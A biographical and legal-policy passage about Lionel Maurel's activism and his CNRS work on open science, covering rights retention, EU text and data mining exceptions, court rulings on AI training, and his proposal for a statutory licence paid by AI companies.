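La Quadrature du Net, which signed the statement against the BnF agreements, is a French association that defends digital rights and freedoms. Its name refers to squaring the circle, a geometrical problem with no solution. The group considers it just as impossible to control the flow of information effectively without harming public freedoms. Free-software activists founded the association in 2008, and it became known for opposing the Hadopi law. It also campaigned for net neutrality and against ACTA, an international agreement on counterfeiting.

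Some lists of La Quadrature du Net's founders include Maurel, but he probably did not help start the group in 2008. He began publishing online in February 2009, almost a year after it appeared. La Quadrature began as an informal collective, and in 2013 nine long-time participants and helpers founded a formal association. This second founding is most likely why some lists include him.

The clearest evidence that he worked with La Quadrature also dates from 2013. That January, he co-wrote a piece in *Libération* with Philippe Aigrain and others. Aigrain, a founder of La Quadrature, had written on information as a commons since the early 2000s. SavoirsCom1 and La Quadrature also helped set up a French Public Domain Day.

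The two organisations shared an interest in copyright reform, net neutrality and privacy, so Maurel could pursue much of the SavoirsCom1 manifesto through either. It is less clear which of La Quadrature's proposals on copyright or personal data he worked on, or whether he is still active in either group.

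## Open science and AI law at the CNRS

By April 2019 Maurel was a deputy scientific director of the CNRS's institute for the humanities and social sciences, then called InSHS and later renamed CNRS Sciences humaines & sociales. The earliest dated record of him there is SNCS's *Compte rendu de la deuxième réunion du CSI InSHS* (2019), the minutes of a meeting of the institute's scientific council on 23 April. The minutes at first misspell his name as "Morel". It is unclear how long he had held the post.

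In 2012 the SavoirsCom1 manifesto demanded open access to research. Seven years later the government had adopted much the same aim, and Maurel's job was to help put it into practice in about 300 research units. He and the director of InSHS, François-Joseph Ruggiu, described the change in an editorial in the institute's January 2020 newsletter. They wrote that open access had been a movement researchers could choose to join, whereas open science was becoming a public policy that covered data and software as well as articles.

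The editorial introduced the CNRS roadmap published in November 2019. The CNRS wanted all its publications to be openly accessible and its research data to be easy to find and reuse. It also wanted to promote text and data mining and change how it evaluated researchers. Nationally, 41% of publications were open, but the shares were lower in Maurel's disciplines, at 34.1% in the humanities and 29.7% in the social sciences. The two men advised caution with these figures because the survey relied mainly on DOIs, permanent identifiers that many publications in these disciplines still lacked.

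### From the institute to the DDOR

Most of the institute's deputy directors are researchers who follow the laboratories of one or two disciplines, but Maurel's work covered all of them. InSHS's *Guide de l'Institut* lists him as responsible for open science, scientific publishing and research data. He also dealt with the Maisons des Sciences de l'Homme, 22 centres across France that the CNRS runs with universities. His team oversaw the institute's support for journals and the development of publishing hubs at universities. He and a colleague supervised a CNRS report on these hubs, *Les pôles éditoriaux* (Aschehoug, 2022). Some of the job was still close to library work, since he sat on the working group for the Campus Condorcet's shared library near Paris, which brings together almost fifty research libraries.

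Maurel also represented the institute on the steering committee of the DDOR, the CNRS department for open research data and open-access publishing, and moved to that department in 2025. CNRS Sciences humaines & sociales' *Guide de l'Institut* (2025) still listed his old portfolio in January. The programme for CNRS Sciences humaines & sociales' *Accueil des nouveaux entrantes et entrants* (2025) lists him as deputy scientific director, helping to lead a workshop for new staff on 1 April. By 15 October, when he gave the talk *TDM et IA* (2025), he was signing as a research engineer at the DDOR. The programme for CNRS's November conference, *La mort annoncée des publications scientifiques ?* (2025), describes him as co-head of scientific publishing and open access. He took part in a round table there with an executive from the publisher Elsevier.

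The institute's undated online directory entry, InSHS's *Lionel Maurel*, still gave his earlier title in April 2026, but it is almost certainly out of date. Maurel used his DDOR title again in February 2026, in the slides of *Intelligence artificielle et publications scientifiques*. The institute's next programme for new staff, CNRS Sciences humaines & sociales' *Accueil des nouveaux entrantes et entrants* (2026), does not mention him, and another deputy director led the workshop on data.

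### How researchers keep the right to share an article

Researchers who publish in a journal often sign a contract that transfers the economic rights to the publisher, and they then need permission to put their own articles online. Maurel was teaching CNRS staff about these contracts by October 2021, in *Libre Accès et Science Ouverte* (2021).

The 2016 Digital Republic law lets French researchers post the accepted manuscript of a paper, whatever their publishing contract says, if public money paid for most of the research. The accepted manuscript is the author's final text before the publisher lays it out. Researchers must wait six months in science and medicine, or twelve in the humanities and social sciences. Alain Schuhl, the CNRS's deputy chief executive for science, explained this rule and a faster method in a 2023 talk, *Science ouverte, partage des données et évaluation de la recherche*.

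The faster method, called rights retention, depends on the order of the steps. Before submitting the article, the author puts a CC BY licence on the manuscript and adds a sentence naming the funder and stating that the licence covers any accepted version. GDR EMILI (2023), a presentation for researchers, gives a standard wording for this. The author repeats the notice on each later version and only then signs the publisher's contract. Because the public already has permission to use the manuscript, the publisher takes its rights subject to that permission, though it keeps control of its own typeset version. The author can deposit the manuscript in HAL, the national open archive that the CNRS created in 2001, on the day the article appears.

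A historian whose article comes out in March 2026 would have to wait until March 2027 to deposit it under the 2016 law, but could deposit it immediately with rights retention.

The CNRS prefers this route to journals that make articles free by charging the author. Schuhl estimated that if every journal did so, the CNRS would pay three times as much as it does now and many countries could not afford to publish. The CNRS also put pressure on its own researchers, whose annual activity reports count only publications they have deposited in an open archive. The open share of publications from CNRS units rose from 49% for 2017 to 79% for 2021. This is weak evidence for rights retention, though, because most of the rise came before France's main research funding agency, the ANR, made the method compulsory for its projects in its 2022 plan.

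A publisher can still reject a manuscript that carries the notice, or ask the author to sign a contract that contradicts it. A young researcher who needs the publication is badly placed to argue. The ANR and the European Union's Horizon Europe programme both require the method, so researchers with their funding can reply that they have no choice.

CC BY also allows commercial use, so an AI company may copy researchers' articles as long as it gives credit. Maurel had accepted commercial use of his own writing long before, and had gone further by choosing CC0 for his blog.

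### Two exceptions for text and data mining

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of digital texts and data to find patterns, trends and correlations. A computer has to copy the texts to analyse them, so without a legal exception, a team that wanted to mine thousands of articles would have to negotiate with every publisher and sometimes with database owners.

Maurel recounted in October 2025 that Britain, Germany and Japan had passed exceptions for research in the 2010s. France followed in 2016, after long debates, with an exception in the same Digital Republic law. But the law left the details to decrees that the government never issued, so French researchers could not safely use the exception.

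The European copyright directive of 2019 replaced it with two exceptions, which France adopted by ordinance in 2021. Article 3 covers public research. It allows researchers, libraries, archives and museums to mine any kind of protected material, including images, music and software, as long as they have lawful access to it through a subscription or on the open web. Rightholders receive no payment and cannot forbid the mining by contract. The work must be non-profit, although a laboratory may have a private partner. The team may keep its copies if it stores them securely, and may let other researchers reuse them, but may not make the source files public.

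Article 4 covers everyone else and any purpose, including profit, but rightholders can opt out. Maurel pointed out that no exception had worked this way before. Normally, an exception applies even if the rightholder objects. The opt-out somewhat resembles Google's approach to scanning books, which he had rejected for France in 2008.

Suppose a CNRS laboratory and a start-up both want to trace how sociologists have used the word "class" in 50,000 articles. The laboratory can copy every article in the journals its library subscribes to, even if the subscription contract bans robots. It can publish its counts and graphs, but not the articles. The start-up must either exclude every journal that has opted out or buy a licence.

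Neither exception deals with personal data. A researcher who mines social-media posts may have a right to copy them but still have to comply with the GDPR, the European data-protection regulation. Maurel advised researchers that the GDPR gives them considerable flexibility. Public laboratories can generally rely on their public-interest mission rather than on each person's consent, and they may keep data for longer. He also warned that replacing names with aliases does not make data anonymous, because someone can reverse the process.

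### Does mining include training an AI model?

The 2019 directive does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", and lawyers disagree about whether its exceptions cover the training of AI models. One argument that they do is that training closely fits the definition of mining, because it is an automated analysis of texts that extracts correlations from them. Another is that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that supply general-purpose models to respect opt-outs, which would make little sense if Article 4 could never apply to training.

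The main argument against applying the text and data mining exception to generative AI is that a model may retain some of its training data. A sociologist who mines articles produces a graph, but a chatbot can sometimes reproduce the text. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich accepted this argument in a case brought by GEMA, the German music-rights society, against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to a law firm's commentary that Maurel quoted, the court thought the exception could cover collecting and preparing data, but not training that leaves a lasting copy of a work in the model, because such memorisation goes beyond what analysis requires and damages the author's market.

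An English court ruled differently the same month in the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI. It held that Stability AI's image generator was not itself an infringing copy, since the model did not store the pictures. The two courts disagree on what a model contains, but the English court did not interpret the European exceptions, which the United Kingdom never adopted.

The Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question for all member states. A Hungarian court referred it in 2025, in a press publisher's case against Google, and it was still pending when Maurel spoke in February 2026. The answer matters to public laboratories as well as companies. If training that involves memorisation falls outside the definition of mining, a CNRS team whose model memorises texts could lose the protection of Article 3, even though publishers cannot opt out of that article.

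Maurel's teaching was calmer about works people make with AI. He listed six decisions from the United States, Prague and Beijing on whether such works qualify for copyright, and concluded that copyright's main principles were under strain but holding up overall.

### The bet on fair use

Maurel's February 2026 talk addressed a more political problem, which was that AI companies were now making money from work that the CNRS and the ANR had for years asked researchers to publish under open licences. He quoted a critic who complained that these companies take value from open-access articles without necessarily giving anything back to the universities that produced them.

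Maurel believes the licences themselves do little to stop this. He argued that the large AI companies had made a "bet on fair use", the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. They took every work they could reach and did not particularly seek out those under open licences. A company that needs no permission can ignore an open licence's conditions. Maurel inferred that if the companies win in the American courts, they will not even need open licences.

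Part of the evidence he gave for the bet is an allegation. Authors who sued OpenAI accused AI developers of using "shadow libraries" of pirated books. The early rulings were mixed. In 2025 one American court accepted Meta's fair-use defence, and another accepted Anthropic's for training, on condition that the copies came from a lawful source. A third rejected Ross Intelligence's defence. Ross had used material from the publisher Thomson Reuters to build a legal-research tool, and the court found that this use did not transform the material enough.

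He was equally doubtful that new licences designed for AI would really regulate anything. Lawyers and activists had written many, some of which forbid harmful uses. He saw these licences as a sign of unease among supporters of free licences. Creative Commons was working on "CC signals", which would let people who share data ask AI developers to give something back.

Maurel called the result an "infernal dilemma" for universities. If they keep their articles open, they supply AI companies with content and get little in return. If they retreat from open access, they strengthen the big scientific publishers, which become unavoidable intermediaries between researchers and AI companies. Wiley, Taylor & Francis, Oxford and several others had already sold AI companies access to their content, and Elsevier was selling universities AI tools built on articles that researchers had given it for free.

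How serious the dilemma is depends on the courts, and his argument supports opposite conclusions. If fair use covers training on any copy, even a pirated one, closing the articles would shut out human readers without keeping the articles out of the models, so universities might as well stay open. If companies need a lawful copy, as the court in the Anthropic case required, the dilemma is real, because open articles give them a free and legally safe supply while publishers can charge for the rest. The publishers' deals suggest that AI companies do not rely on fair use alone, although the companies may also be paying for clean files and regular updates.

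Maurel asked whether universities had to choose at all, and whether they should leave the choice to researchers, but he did not recommend an option. He also noted that scientific publishers had kept quiet in the lawsuits against AI companies and asked whether this was a coincidence. He offered no evidence that it was anything more, and publishers have an obvious reason not to sue AI companies that are their customers.

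### A statutory licence for AI

Maurel ended by asking whether the law could create a new kind of reciprocity, for example through a statutory licence like the one that settled the French dispute over library lending in 2003. AI companies could then use all protected works in return for a flat payment, an idea under discussion in China. He recalled that such licences had worked before when technology changed, as with music on the radio.

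One advantage, he said, was that the system would apply on top of open licences and leave them intact. A teacher could still copy a CC BY article for free, while an AI company would pay into the fund whatever licence the article carried. This would answer the complaint about open access without researchers having to choose a more restrictive licence, which would also hinder other readers.

French publishers and authors had so far concentrated on consent. The book publishers' association, the SNE, had drafted a standard clause for opting out of mining, and publishers and authors had jointly sued Meta. A statutory licence would remove the right of refusal they were trying to enforce. A novelist who does not want a machine to imitate her would receive a small payment but could not prevent the use of her books. A publisher that can negotiate its own contract, as *Le Monde* did with OpenAI, might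 earn less from a flat rate.

These are good reasons for a famous novelist or a large newspaper to oppose the idea, but they apply less to people without bargaining power. Some rightholders had already come to support the idea. According to a report that Maurel quoted, 220 French press publishers with 800 titles had asked for a statutory licence, and OpenAI had refused to negotiate a general agreement with them. Their request was narrower than his idea because it concerned the use of their articles in a chatbot's answers. But it shows that a right to refuse is of little use to a small publisher if the other side will not discuss a price.

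Scientific authors have even less to lose, since journals seldom pay them. They are more likely to object that a flat payment gives them no credit. A European licence would also face practical difficulties that Maurel did not discuss. It would probably require a change to the directive, and a company that trained its models in the United States or Japan, where the law is more permissive, might owe nothing unless Europe tied the payment to selling the model there.

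Maurel raised the problem of sharing out the money, especially for academic work, but proposed no formula. Rights retention makes this harder because the same article may exist as a CC BY manuscript in HAL and as a typeset version on the publisher's site, and an AI company may have copied both. If the money goes to copyright holders, much of it will go to the big publishers, whose power he wanted to limit. If it goes to authors, it will reach researchers whom the state already pays to write. It could also be spent on open archives and on journals that charge neither readers nor authors. That would come closest to the reciprocity he sought, but publishers could fairly object that the fund was using payments for their articles to support their competitors.
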